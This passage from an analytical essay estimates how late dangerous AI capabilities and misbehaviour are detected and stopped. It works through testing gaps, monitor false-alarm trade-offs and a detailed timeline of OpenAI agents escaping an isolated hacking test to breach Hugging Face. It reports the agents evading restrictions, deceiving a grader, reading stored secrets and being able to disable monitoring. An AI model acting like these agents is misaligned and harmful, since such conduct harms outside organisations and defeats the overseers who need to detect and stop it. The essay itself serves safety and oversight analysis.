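The July 2026 version relies on regular reports instead of a testing schedule. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering its models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. Between reports, it publishes an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of determining that a model used internally could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or of automating research.

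Those 30 days start when the company makes its judgment, regardless of when the model acquired the ability. If the testers miss the ability, the 30 days never start. The deadline limits how long the public waits to hear of a danger that Anthropic has already recognised, so it is not an estimate of the detection lag. Anthropic can also test more often than it reports, and it still publishes test results with new models.

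Anthropic (2026) notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its first policy. Anyone judging a claim by either company needs the same details: how often the company tests, what triggers an extra test, and which event starts each deadline.

### Agreeing on what the results mean

Anthropic's 2025 policy aimed to finish testing and reach a decision within about a month. A month is probably enough for tests that a computer can score, but experiments with people take much longer. By early 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer use those tests to argue that the risk was low. The tests did not show that the risk was high either, because knowing biology is not the same as being able to make a weapon. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity". The company supported a large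 laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available before they end.

Evaluators can remain uncertain even with good access. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests frontier models, examined how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes much of the confidential evidence as open to several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained significantly uncertain about it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so other experts cannot easily help resolve the question.

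Delays can also be less innocent. Bova and colleagues point out that staff facing a tight deadline may dismiss an early warning as a false alarm, then spend their effort justifying the dismissal. The detection lag, as defined here, continues until someone able to act accepts the finding.

### What testers fail to bring out

The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test gets a model to do and what it can do with better prompts, tools or further training. Anthropic's 2024 review found that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model make several attempts and keeping the best one. A model that solves a problem in one attempt out of ten has an 88% chance of solving it at least once in twenty independent attempts, and an attacker who can recognise a working answer needs only one. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had substantially underestimated its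 models, and began tracking such omissions.

Booz Allen, an American consultancy, scored 18 American and Chinese models on how well they found software flaws and how far they got with a complete attack. The highest score, 80, went to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected organisations. A Claude Sonnet model scored 13. But when the testers connected Sonnet to an attack harness, which is software that gives a model hacking tools and keeps it on task, it performed about as well as Mythos, according to CBINEWS's *最多半年，多款大模型将达到 Mythos 同等的武器化能力* (2026), a Chinese trade-press report on the results. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) concludes that testing models in isolation "materially understates the risk".

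Booz Allen sells cybersecurity services, and a score of 80 on its index does not mean six times the danger of a score of 13. But its forecast gives a rough way to convert the gap into time. It expected most of the other 17 models to match Mythos within six months. If a harness can bring a much weaker model to that level at once, the elicitation gap in this case equals up to about six months of progress.

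Some testers knowingly accept a gap between measured and actual capability. The British government's AI Security Institute limits how much text a model may process in its hacking tests and gives it only simple supporting software. Flare's *Anthropic Mythos, AI, and Cybersecurity* quotes the institute acknowledging that this "understates what models can do", but the limits let it compare models fairly. Such tests are much better for measuring a trend than for deciding whether a particular model is safe.

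Anthropic's 2025 policy set stricter rules for that decision. Testers had to use versions of the model without safety training, because that training might hide an ability by making the model refuse. They also had to account for the tools, further training and expert prompting that a realistic attacker could use. The policy allowed for some improvement in the months after the test, because people keep finding better ways to use the same model. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

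### Tests that become too easy

A test that every new model passes cannot distinguish a slightly dangerous model from a very dangerous one. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of the tasks behind its original time horizons took people eight hours or less, so METR had to find harder ones as models improved. UK AISI began testing models' hacking skills in 2023 with questions in a chat window, moved on to hacking puzzles, and now simulates multi-step attacks.

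Sensitivity, as Bova and colleagues use the term, falls to almost nothing for capabilities beyond the hardest test's range, as in the last column of the table. The lag then includes the time it takes to build a harder test. Evaluators also have limited staff. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its measurements may come some time after a model's release, and that it may skip some models entirely.

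### How far AI moves in the meantime

How much these delays matter depends on how fast AI is improving. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) put the doubling time of METR's time horizons at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The 3.6 months that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026 is about 110 days.

A testing interval that was adequate a few years ago may therefore be too long now. In 2023, Anthropic promised to test every three months. The time horizon grew by about 35% over three months at the historical rate, but grows by about 80% at the current rate. To keep growth between tests at 35%, a developer would now have to test about every seven weeks.

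The growth rate of time horizons is also more certain than the time horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in the estimates of how long tasks take people could make the time horizons too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. At the current rate, time horizons grow by that factor in a little over four months. Someone who plans to act when models can do eight-hour tasks might therefore act four months early or late, even with no other delay.

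METR's tasks are mostly software tasks, and other abilities may grow at different rates. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the think tank IAPS, cites a British government assessment that AI's hacking capabilities are doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously.

Individual models can also be well ahead of the trend. Ho (2026), in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks for the research group Epoch AI and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead in exploiting software flaws. It was less clear how much better the model was at finding them in practice. If capability doubles every four months, seven months of progress is a factor of about 3.4. A developer that had scheduled its hacking tests by the trend would have expected this level of skill about seven months later. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally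 hacked Hugging Face* shows a similarly large leap for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

Podcast host Rob Wiblin was evenly split on whether people had overstated the abilities of Mythos. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, he argues that people were mainly worried about its ability to find serious unknown flaws in important software, an ability that no good benchmark measures. He also concedes that people were "sleeping on AI and cyber" until Mythos drew their attention to it.

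If the hacking abilities of earlier models were already dangerous, we can roughly date how late people recognized the danger. IAPS describes sophisticated hacking abilities in models throughout 2025 and a notable jump with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, two months before Mythos. On that assumption, the detection lag was about two months for whatever was new in Opus 4.6 and longer for the abilities of 2025. Many people who could have acted on the earlier results apparently did not see what they meant, though testers may not have missed anything.

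Forecasts can help with timing, but they go out of date quickly. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a forecast, made early in 2026, that the best time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. A month later, Opus 4.6 was already at about 12 hours, and it had come out two and a half months after a model that managed five. In November, Kinniment and colleagues put the best public models at up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks, so the forecast may not have been far off. But anyone who had relied on smooth growth in the spring would have been unpleasantly surprised.

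### Adding up the lag

The delays combine as follows:

**lag from tests = elicitation gap + wait for the next test + time to run and interpret it − lead time.**

In a hypothetical example, a company fears models that can do a certain kind of dangerous task that takes a skilled person eight hours. It tests every six months and needs one month to run the tests and interpret them. Its elicitation gap is worth four months of progress, which is less than the Booz Allen result suggests. The average wait for the next test is three months, so without any lead time, the company learns of the danger 4 + 3 + 1 = 8 months late on average and 4 + 6 + 1 = 11 months late at worst.

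The company can raise the alarm when models can do shorter tasks of the same kind. If the time horizon for these tasks doubles every 3.6 months, models can do two-hour tasks 7.2 months before they can do eight-hour ones. The last column assumes that the dangerous model arrives seven months ahead of trend, as Mythos did in hacking, which shortens the lead time by seven months.

| Alarm set at tasks of | Lead time on trend | Average case | Worst case on trend | Worst case, model seven months ahead of trend |
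|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | none | 8 months late | 11 months late | 11 months late |
| 2 hours | 7 months | 1 month late | 4 months late | 11 months late |
| 1 hour | 11 months | 3 months early | about on time | 7 months late |
| 15 minutes | 18 months | 10 months early | 7 months early | on time |

"On time" here means only that the company recognises the danger on the day it begins. It still has to decide on a withdrawal and carry it out. To recognise the danger on time in the worst case, the company has to raise the alarm at 15-minute tasks, which in an average case would mean stopping ten months before the danger begins. Few companies would keep to such a rule, particularly if their competitors had not adopted it.

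Better testing would allow a more reasonable alarm. If the company tested every month, spent two weeks on the results and halved its elicitation gap to two months, its worst-case lag, excluding lead time, would fall from 11 months to 3.5. An alarm at one-hour tasks would then be just early enough, even for a model seven months ahead of trend. But two weeks is far too short for a laboratory trial like the one Anthropic supported, so for biological weapons the company would have to act on the quick tests. Anthropic's models already pass most of those.

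## Estimating how late misbehaviour is noticed in use

When tests miss a danger, people learn of it only once the model misbehaves, either with customers or inside the company that made it. A log or monitor first records a sign of trouble. Somebody then has to look at the record, and somebody with the authority to stop the system has to understand what it means. The detection lag ends only when that last step is complete. Weeks can pass between the steps, and a company that says it "detected" a problem could mean any of them.

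The best-documented case is the Hugging Face break-in. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability on computers it had tried to isolate from the internet, and its agents got out. OpenAI's August technical report gives many of the times to the minute, so readers can work out how long each stage took.

### The Hugging Face timeline

| Date (2026, UTC) | Event or decision |
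|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission. Around the same time, an internal team notices |
| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to a hacking test. On-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | A second alert follows the failure of an internal server. OpenAI takes the server offline and rebuilds it |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again |
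| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion. The next day OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A security alert starts the investigation that uncovers the agents' activity |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in, tells Hugging Face and blocks the hacking test completely |
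| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 23 July | Staff report that all work with the main model's family has stopped |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model and its derivatives |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down one more checkpoint (a saved version of a model) from the same family, which it had found later |

OpenAI had a chance to stop the hacking test on 27 June, when responders saw that agents were misusing an internal server. They traced the misuse to the test and let it run. Their decision is understandable, because a hacking test produces strange traffic even when it goes well. On 5 July they found that someone had taken administrator control of the server. They closed the gaps they knew of and restarted the tests two days later, and the agents were back on the internet within about a day. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026),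 the leaders handling the July outage did not know how the agents had been communicating or why it mattered, although an internal team had seen some of this in May.

OpenAI did not end the attack on Hugging Face. KQED reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down by itself, days before OpenAI made the connection. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had been in contact with each other and about 700 joined the attack. The attack wound down after many agents' runs ended on 12 July, and the investigators could not say why so many ended at once.

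Hugging Face was also quicker to notice, taking roughly two to five days. The break-in began early on Saturday 11 July, and the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published the following Thursday, dates the detection to "earlier this week". The company used AI to pick the real signals out of its security data, and then to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. The commercial models it tried first refused to process the attack data because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, so it switched to an open-weight model on its own computers. It has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

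### How the starting point changes the verdict

Suppose the harm is that agents obtain confidential data from Hugging Face. They first did so at 04:38 on 11 July, so that is the point of no return. The table counts from four moments when someone might say the danger began.

| Danger begins | Harm lag | Time until the decisive alert | Time until OpenAI began stopping the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| First unauthorised internet access, 26 May | 45 days | 54 days | 54 days |
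| First security alert, 27 June | 14 days | 22 days | 22 days |
| Renewed internet access, 8 July | 3.2 days | 11.5 days | 11.7 days |
| First confidential data obtained, 11 July | none | 8.3 days | 8.5 days |

The stop came about eight and a half days too late in every row, because both times are counted from the same start. But the choice of start date affects what seems to have gone wrong. Counting from 26 May, OpenAI had more than six weeks to act. Employees saw the problem almost at once, and even a slow company could have acted in time if the right person had understood what they saw. This suggests a need for clearer rules on who must be told about odd behaviour. Counting from 8 July, OpenAI had three days, and the alert that exposed the agents came only after eleven, which suggests a need for better monitoring.

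Either date is defensible. Some of the May activity came from unrelated research, and the July break-in depended on new security flaws, so 8 July is the fairer start for timing the attack. The case for May is that agents were already getting round their restrictions then, and that was the danger OpenAI needed to recognise. Starting on 11 July makes no sense for judging prevention, because it leaves no time to prevent anything.

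The figures also depend on when counting starts and what counts as harm. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI did not know about the breach until a week after it happened. That is correct counting from the end of the break-in, but the delay from its start was nine days. If the harm is a break-in at any outside company, the point of no return comes earlier, at 08:30 on 9 July, when agents got into an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal. The harm lag from 8 July is then only 32 hours.

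The split between detection lag and decision lag depends on what the on-call staff understood on 27 June. If they recognised the danger and chose to continue, the detection lag was 32 days and the decision lag was 22. If they didn't recognise it, which fits OpenAI's account better, nearly all of the 54 days was detection lag and the decision took less than six hours. Even in those hours, between the alert and the first stop on 19 July, agents read 956 stored keys and other secrets belonging to OpenAI.

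The rollback lag can also be measured in two ways. Blocking the hacking test took about a day, but shutting down every related checkpoint took ten days, even though only a small number of OpenAI staff had been using the main model. Counted from 26 May, the total stopping time was therefore 55 or 64 days.

### What OpenAI changed

Before the incident, OpenAI used AI monitors to read its agents' written reasoning in many of its large training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not in these hacking tests. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and paused some training afterwards. It now requires such monitoring whenever it gives tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol during training or testing. For its next generation of models, the Astra class, it requires monitoring for all use with tools.

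The response procedure has changed too. The system is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour, and staff then have 30 minutes from the alert to rule out a real problem or pause the activity. The company is building tools to let responders halt every run of a certain kind at once and to end a test if nobody answers the page. It is also writing down who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it. Eventually, it wants shutdowns for severe problems to happen without human involvement.

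The 30-minute rule requires whoever wants to continue to show that nothing is wrong. On 27 June, staff let the test run because they saw no need to stop it. Had the rule been in place then, it might not have made a difference, because staff had a plausible explanation, and tired people at night may accept "it's only the hacking test" as proof of a false alarm.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In July the company took five and a half hours to go from an alert to the first stop, so a day would probably have been enough to prevent that breach. But the estimate implies only that the alarm would have come before the early morning of 10 July, so it could still have come after the agents got into the Modal customer's application, some 20 hours before that. OpenAI also made the estimate with hindsight.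 During its investigation it tuned its monitors to find the kinds of behaviour that had occurred, and if the current system benefited from that tuning, it may do less well on unfamiliar behaviour.

### False alarms and delay

Quickest change detection is the statistical problem of balancing false alarms against delay. A monitor receives a series of readings whose pattern changes at an unknown moment, and it should raise the alarm soon after the change but rarely before it.

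In a standard method, the monitor calculates how much more likely each reading would be if the agent were misbehaving than if it were not. It adds the logarithm of that ratio to a running total, resets the total to zero whenever it turns negative, and raises an alarm when it passes a threshold. Ordinary readings tend to lower the total, while misbehaviour raises it. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but slower detection.

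Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that no method can do much better. If γ is the average time between false alarms and I is the average amount that each reading adds to the total once misbehaviour has begun, then for rare false alarms the shortest possible average delay, in the least favourable case, is about

**ln(γ) / I.**

The quantity I measures the strength of the signal. For a given strength, fewer false alarms always mean a longer delay. The same trade-off appears in a related problem that Albert Shiryaev had already solved in 1963. In that problem, the designer has some idea of when the change is likely to come and limits the probability of a false alarm instead of how often false alarms occur.

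A hypothetical company runs 1,000 agents around the clock and scores each one's behaviour every hour. A well-behaved agent's scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. When an agent misbehaves, its mean score rises to 0.5 if the signal is weak or to 1 if it is strong. For a bell curve, I is half the square of that rise, which gives 0.125 per hour for the weak signal and 0.5 per hour for the strong one.

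If the company accepts one false alarm a day in total, each agent may cause one only every 1,000 days, so γ is 24,000 hours. Lorden's formula then gives a delay of 81 hours for the weak signal. The formula is exact only in the limit of large γ. At these rates, (ln(γI) − 1)/I is a closer approximation, and it gives (ln 3,000 − 1)/0.125, or about 56 hours.

| False alarms from all agents together | Average delay, weak signal | Average delay, strong signal |
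|---|---|---|
| One a day | 56 hours | 17 hours |
| One a week | 72 hours | 21 hours |
| One a month | 83 hours | 24 hours |

In July, OpenAI's agents took 76.5 hours to get from the internet to confidential data at Hugging Face, and the company took five and a half hours to start stopping them. With the weak signal, a monitor that gave one false alarm a day would typically have been in time, at about 62 hours. At one false alarm a week, the stop would have come less than an hour late, and at one a month, about twelve hours late. These are averages, so even the monitor with one false alarm a day would sometimes be too late.

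With the strong signal, all three settings leave at least 45 hours to spare. Improving the signal helps much more than lowering the threshold and accepting extra false alarms, but it takes research, whereas a company can lower its threshold immediately.

OpenAI seems to have had room to handle more alerts. Ellis (2026), in *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks*, reports that over five months the company's monitor for coding agents read tens of millions of records of their work. It raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, or about seven a day, and none at the highest level. Many of the moderate alerts came from deliberate tests of the monitor. At half an hour per alert, reviewing them would take one person three and a half hours a day. A company that size could review several times as many, at least until false alarms became so common that staff began dismissing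 real ones.

The calculation assumes that one agent misbehaves alone and that the signal stays equally strong. When hundreds of agents misbehave together, a monitor that pools the evidence about them should be faster than the table suggests. But detection will take longer if the monitor has to see a longer stretch of work before it can judge. OpenAI pointed out in July that watching single actions is no longer enough for agents that work for days, because each step can look harmless. Agents can also interfere with the monitor, and no choice of threshold helps if they switch it off, because it then provides no signal. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November, and his complaint notes that the company had reported finding agents inside it that could suppress alerts and switch monitoring off (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the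 Hugging Face hack*).

### How long intruders go unnoticed

One bad incident is a poor basis for an estimate, so it helps to compare it with ordinary computer intrusions, for which there are many more cases. Security firms measure dwell time, the time an intruder spends inside a network before anyone detects it. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives a median of 14 days for the intrusions that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated in 2025, up from 11 days the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean IT workers who had got inside companies. Some intruders stayed for nearly 400 days. Companies commonly keep their logs for only 90 days, so they may be unable to find out how those intruders got in.

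Mandiant (2026) attributes the increase largely to a group of intruders who hide in network equipment that companies seldom monitor. Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases, up from 43%.

OpenAI's detection lag was 11.5 days if counted from 8 July, slightly shorter than the median for intrusions. If counted from May, it was 54 days, nearly four times the median but less than half the figure for espionage. A couple of weeks is a reasonable first guess for an agent that makes no great effort to hide, but the espionage figure is more appropriate for one that hides from its supervisors. OpenAI found that its agents had tried to deceive the automated grader of their test, but found little evidence that they had tried to deceive human reviewers. A model that tried to deceive the reviewers too would probably have stayed unnoticed for longer.

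These medians may be too low, because they leave out intrusions that nobody has discovered. They also cover only organisations that called in Mandiant. But a developer can read its agents' reasoning, which no company can do with a human spy, so good monitoring might make the lag much shorter than any in Mandiant's figures.

Kutscher advises companies to treat routine malware alerts as urgent, since a minor intrusion often comes shortly before a serious one. OpenAI's alert of 27 June came two weeks before the break-in.

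### Deadlines for telling the authorities

Government time limits for reporting AI incidents start only when the developer knows about the incident. California gives developers of frontier models 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, according to CounselStack's copy of the statute. New York's RAISE Act sets a limit of 72 hours. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

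If all three had covered the Hugging Face incident, the deadlines would have been as follows.

| Rule | If the clock started on 26 May | If the clock started on 20 July |
|---|---|---|
| California, 15 days | 10 June | 4 August |
| New York, 72 hours | 29 May | 23 July |
| EU code, cybersecurity breach, 5 days | 31 May | 25 July |

OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July, before every date in the last column. If someone had been required to report what the internal team saw in May, officials would have known at least a month before the break-in. They might not have acted on a report that agents had reached the internet during training, but the company would still have had to decide what it thought the behaviour meant.

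California's law did not apply even to the break-in. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists what the law covers, including a loss of control that causes injury or major property damage and a model that deliberately evades its developer's safeguards. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, although the second of these categories seems to describe what happened in July. OpenAI has since asked the state to toughen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

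The EU's deadlines also have gaps. In another incident, OpenAI's agents filled a German wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that this fitted neither the code's category for security breaches nor the one for serious harm. It also cites a Reuters report that the company's leaders had known about the incident for weeks without disclosing it. If that is right, the detection lag had already ended for the people able to act, and only the public still did not know.

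OpenAI has begun to fill the gap voluntarily. In September, its *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out how the company will investigate and disclose misalignment, and came with six reports on cases from the previous six months. There are apparently many more. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state's lawsuit alleges OpenAI officials told the state they had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If OpenAI published when each incident began, when someone first noticed it and when someone stopped it, outsiders could estimate a typical detection lag instead of relying on one notorious case.

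## Estimating how soon harm can no longer be prevented

The point of no return usually comes before any visible damage. We can find it by working backwards from the damage to the last moment when stopping the AI would have made a difference. For the hospital model, that moment was just before the criminals' program could run without the model. If a harm spreads by itself, it is just before the spread becomes too fast to contain. If people have come to depend on a system, it is the last moment when they could replace the system without serious harm.

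### Seconds to hours

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to the next without anyone's help. The Slammer worm appeared shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003. It carried no instructions to do damage, but its traffic clogged networks so badly that airlines cancelled flights and cash machines failed. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) found in *Inside the Slammer Worm* that it infected at least 75,000 machines, and that it reached more than 90% of all vulnerable machines within 10 minutes.

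The same team's technical report, *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003), gives an early doubling time of 8.5 seconds. A worm that picks its targets at random grows exponentially at first and slows down as uninfected machines become scarce. If it starts from one machine and its early doubling time is d, the time it takes to infect half of N vulnerable machines is about

**d × log₂(N).**

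For 75,000 machines, the formula gives 16.2 doublings, or 138 seconds. Towards the end, Slammer spread a little more slowly than this because it had used up the bandwidth it needed. To hold it to 1,000 machines, somebody would have had to block it worldwide within about 85 seconds. Many network operators were filtering out its traffic within an hour, which is quick by ordinary standards, but the worm had infected almost every vulnerable machine long before the first filters went up.

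The Code Red worm of 2001 infected more machines, about 359,000, but the number infected doubled only every 37 minutes. By the same formula, the worm needed about 11 hours to reach half of them, which is enough time for people to respond.

Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw about six months before Slammer appeared, so people had that long to prevent the outbreak. Once it began, they had about two minutes to stop it.

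On 1 August 2012, a software error caused Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, to place unwanted orders for 45 minutes. According to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the SEC, the financial regulator, a technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. When the market opened at 9:30, old code on that server kept placing orders after it had bought or sold everything the customers wanted. Knight made 4 million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and eventually lost more than $460 million.

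If the losses built up evenly, Knight lost about $10 million a minute, and after about 9:40 it was too late to prevent a $100 million loss. Senior staff saw the unwanted shares piling up at the opening, so detection was not the main problem. But Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its engineers tried to repair this one while it was still trading. One attempt made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked.

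From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails identifying the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally ignored them. Staff who acted on the first email would have had 99 minutes to prevent the $100 million loss, instead of ten. Knight also had a $2 million limit on the account where the shares were accumulating, but had not connected it to anything that could halt trading.

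OpenAI's new 30-minute rule might have saved Knight about a third of its losses, but it would not have helped against Slammer. Anyone who says that people could stop an AI system that causes harm this quickly has to point to an automatic cut-off, and should be able to say when it was last tested.

### Days to weeks

Most attacks on software take longer than Slammer did. An attacker has to find a flaw, write a program that exploits it, and reach machines whose owners have not installed a patch. The table shows how long this takes, using figures from the security firms Mandiant (Kutscher and Help Net Security, *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*), VulnCheck (Garrity, 2026, *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*) and Rapid7 (*Threat Landscape Report Infographic*).

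| Measure | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Google and Mandiant: average time to exploit a flaw | 63 days (2018) | −7 days (2025) |
| VulnCheck: median time from publication of a flaw to known exploitation | 120 days (2025) | 80 days (first half of 2026) |
| Rapid7: median time until a flaw joins the US government's list of exploited flaws | 8.5 days | 5 days (2025) |

A negative time means that attackers typically started before a patch existed. The figures differ so much partly because the firms count different flaws. VulnCheck's list is far longer than the government's, which included only 12 of the 61 flaws that VulnCheck saw attackers use against its decoy machines in the first half of 2026.

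Defenders are slow by all of these measures except VulnCheck's. Poireault (2026) reports in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* that organisations took a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting, based on February data. The US government now recommends patching the most dangerous flaws in as little as three days.

Three days is not overcautious. Early in 2026, an AI agent found a serious flaw in software made by BeyondTrust. *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (Greig, 2026) reports that Google's researchers saw one group of attackers exploiting the flaw within four days of its publication and five more groups within seven. The count may now need to start before publication. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a programmer whose AI agents found a flaw before the public patch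 was out, when he knew only roughly what it was about.

In another campaign that year, an attacker used AI agents to break into servers running PaperCut, a print-management program. GreyNoise's *AI-Orchestrated Campaign Against PaperCut NG/MF* reports that the attacker went from an empty workspace to a first real victim in just under four hours, and eventually compromised at least 440 servers in 48 countries. Once the campaign was running at scale, the attacker hit 11 organisations within 26 seconds, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI-Orchestrated PaperCut Attack Compromises 440 Servers Across 48 Countries*.

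The time available to stop the AI is the few hours or days between a model finding a flaw and the attacker having a program that exploits the flaw without the model. After that, only patching can protect the remaining victims, unless the attacker needs the model to run every intrusion.

It is less clear that AI has changed the overall pace much so far. Garrity found that attackers had exploited only 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI, or 1.3%, about the same share as for flaws in general. In the first half of 2026, roughly 200 flaws came under attack within a month of publication, much as in earlier periods, although people were publishing far more flaws. Garrity calls the effect "real but modest". Kutscher did not consider 2025 a year in which AI directly caused the breaches. I would therefore use these figures as evidence of how fast this kind of harm can happen, and be more careful about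 using them to estimate how often AI will cause it.

### Months

A biological attack usually takes months to prepare because it requires laboratory work. In 2016, a Canadian team of experienced virologists took about six months to rebuild horsepox, a relative of smallpox. Amateurs would probably take much longer, or fail. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo spent years and a great deal of money on biological weapons, but nobody fell ill when it sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo in 1993.

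Not all of those months count towards the harm lag. Suppose an attacker starts work on 1 March and could release a pathogen on 1 September. If the attacker needs only written instructions and gets them from a model on 3 March, the point of no return is 3 March, because nobody can take the instructions back. If the attacker keeps asking the model why experiments have failed, and needs the last answer on 25 July, withdrawing the model at any time before then could prevent the attack. Withdrawing it on 1 May could therefore prevent only the second attack. The developer is unlikely to know which kind of attacker it faces, so the cautious estimate of the harm lag is two days, from 1 March to 3 March.

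The police, DNA suppliers and health agencies could still use the remaining months to try to prevent the attack. They may well succeed, but being able to halt AI would not help them.

Visible damage comes later still. In the 2001 anthrax attacks, which killed five people in the United States, the attacker mailed the first letters on about 18 September, and doctors confirmed the first case on 4 October. More letters were postmarked 9 October, so the attacker continued even after the public knew about the attack.

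### Years

The slowest harm in this debate is a gradual loss of human influence. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that this could happen without a hostile AI or any single breakthrough. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does more of this work, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want, and people have less power to make them respond. Each step may look sensible, since a company or country that refuses to use AI risks falling behind those that use it.

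We can estimate the point of no return for a single institution, though nobody can date it for a whole society. A hypothetical tax office with 1,000 examiners introduces AI and stops replacing the 100 who leave each year. The office would need 600 examiners to manage without AI, and each examiner can train one recruit over two years. If nobody leaves during the training, the office needs at least 300 remaining examiners to get back to 600 within two years.

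| Years since AI was introduced | Examiners left | Examiners two years after a decision to rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 600 | 1,200 |
| 6 | 400 | 800 |
| 7 | 300 | 600 |
| 8 | 200 | 400 |

If recovery takes two years, the harm can no longer be prevented after the end of year seven. Tax returns may be going out faster than ever at that point, and no one would see any sign of a problem in the service.

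A slow decline can also end abruptly. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes small disruptions that weaken a society's resilience until a critical event causes a catastrophe. In the tax office, that event might be an outage in year nine.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. If progress stalled, or a crisis made people take work back from AI, the harm lag would be longer and might never end. Kulveit and colleagues also think people can prevent this loss of influence, but expect this to take international coordination, regulation and much new research.

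### Danger before release

Some harms can begin before public release, as the attack on Hugging Face did. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) warns of theft and misuse by employees, and of a model that pursues goals nobody intended, perhaps by sabotaging research or copying itself to outside computers.

METR compares AI with dangerous pathogens, which need strict security while they are still in the laboratory. It accepts that tests before release prevent many harms, but wants developers to test models at least before widespread internal use. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) also recommends that companies extend their safety policies to internal use, including tests for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals.

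METR also points out that training is harder to reverse than release. A company can stop offering a model to customers or using it internally, but thieves can still take the weights as long as the company keeps them. Suppose a company finishes training on 1 January 2027 and plans a release on 1 April, and thieves copy the weights on 10 February. The harm lag for misuse of the stolen copy is 40 days from the end of training. Someone who counts from release would start 50 days after the point of no return.

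Internal use could also speed up AI research itself, which would shorten many of the other times. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) considered what would happen if AI took over AI research completely and set off a rapid run of improvements. They guessed that this would have about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten years into that time.

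If progress became three times as fast, METR's time horizon would double every 1.2 months instead of every 3.6. During a six-month response, it would grow 32-fold instead of about threefold. An alarm set at two-hour tasks would give less than two and a half months' warning of eight-hour tasks, down from about seven.

These are guesses about a situation nobody has observed, and a shortage of computing power for experiments could keep the real figure much lower. The time horizons METR measures already double faster than they used to, but it is hard to tell how much of that is due to AI doing research.

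### When a slow harm gives no extra time

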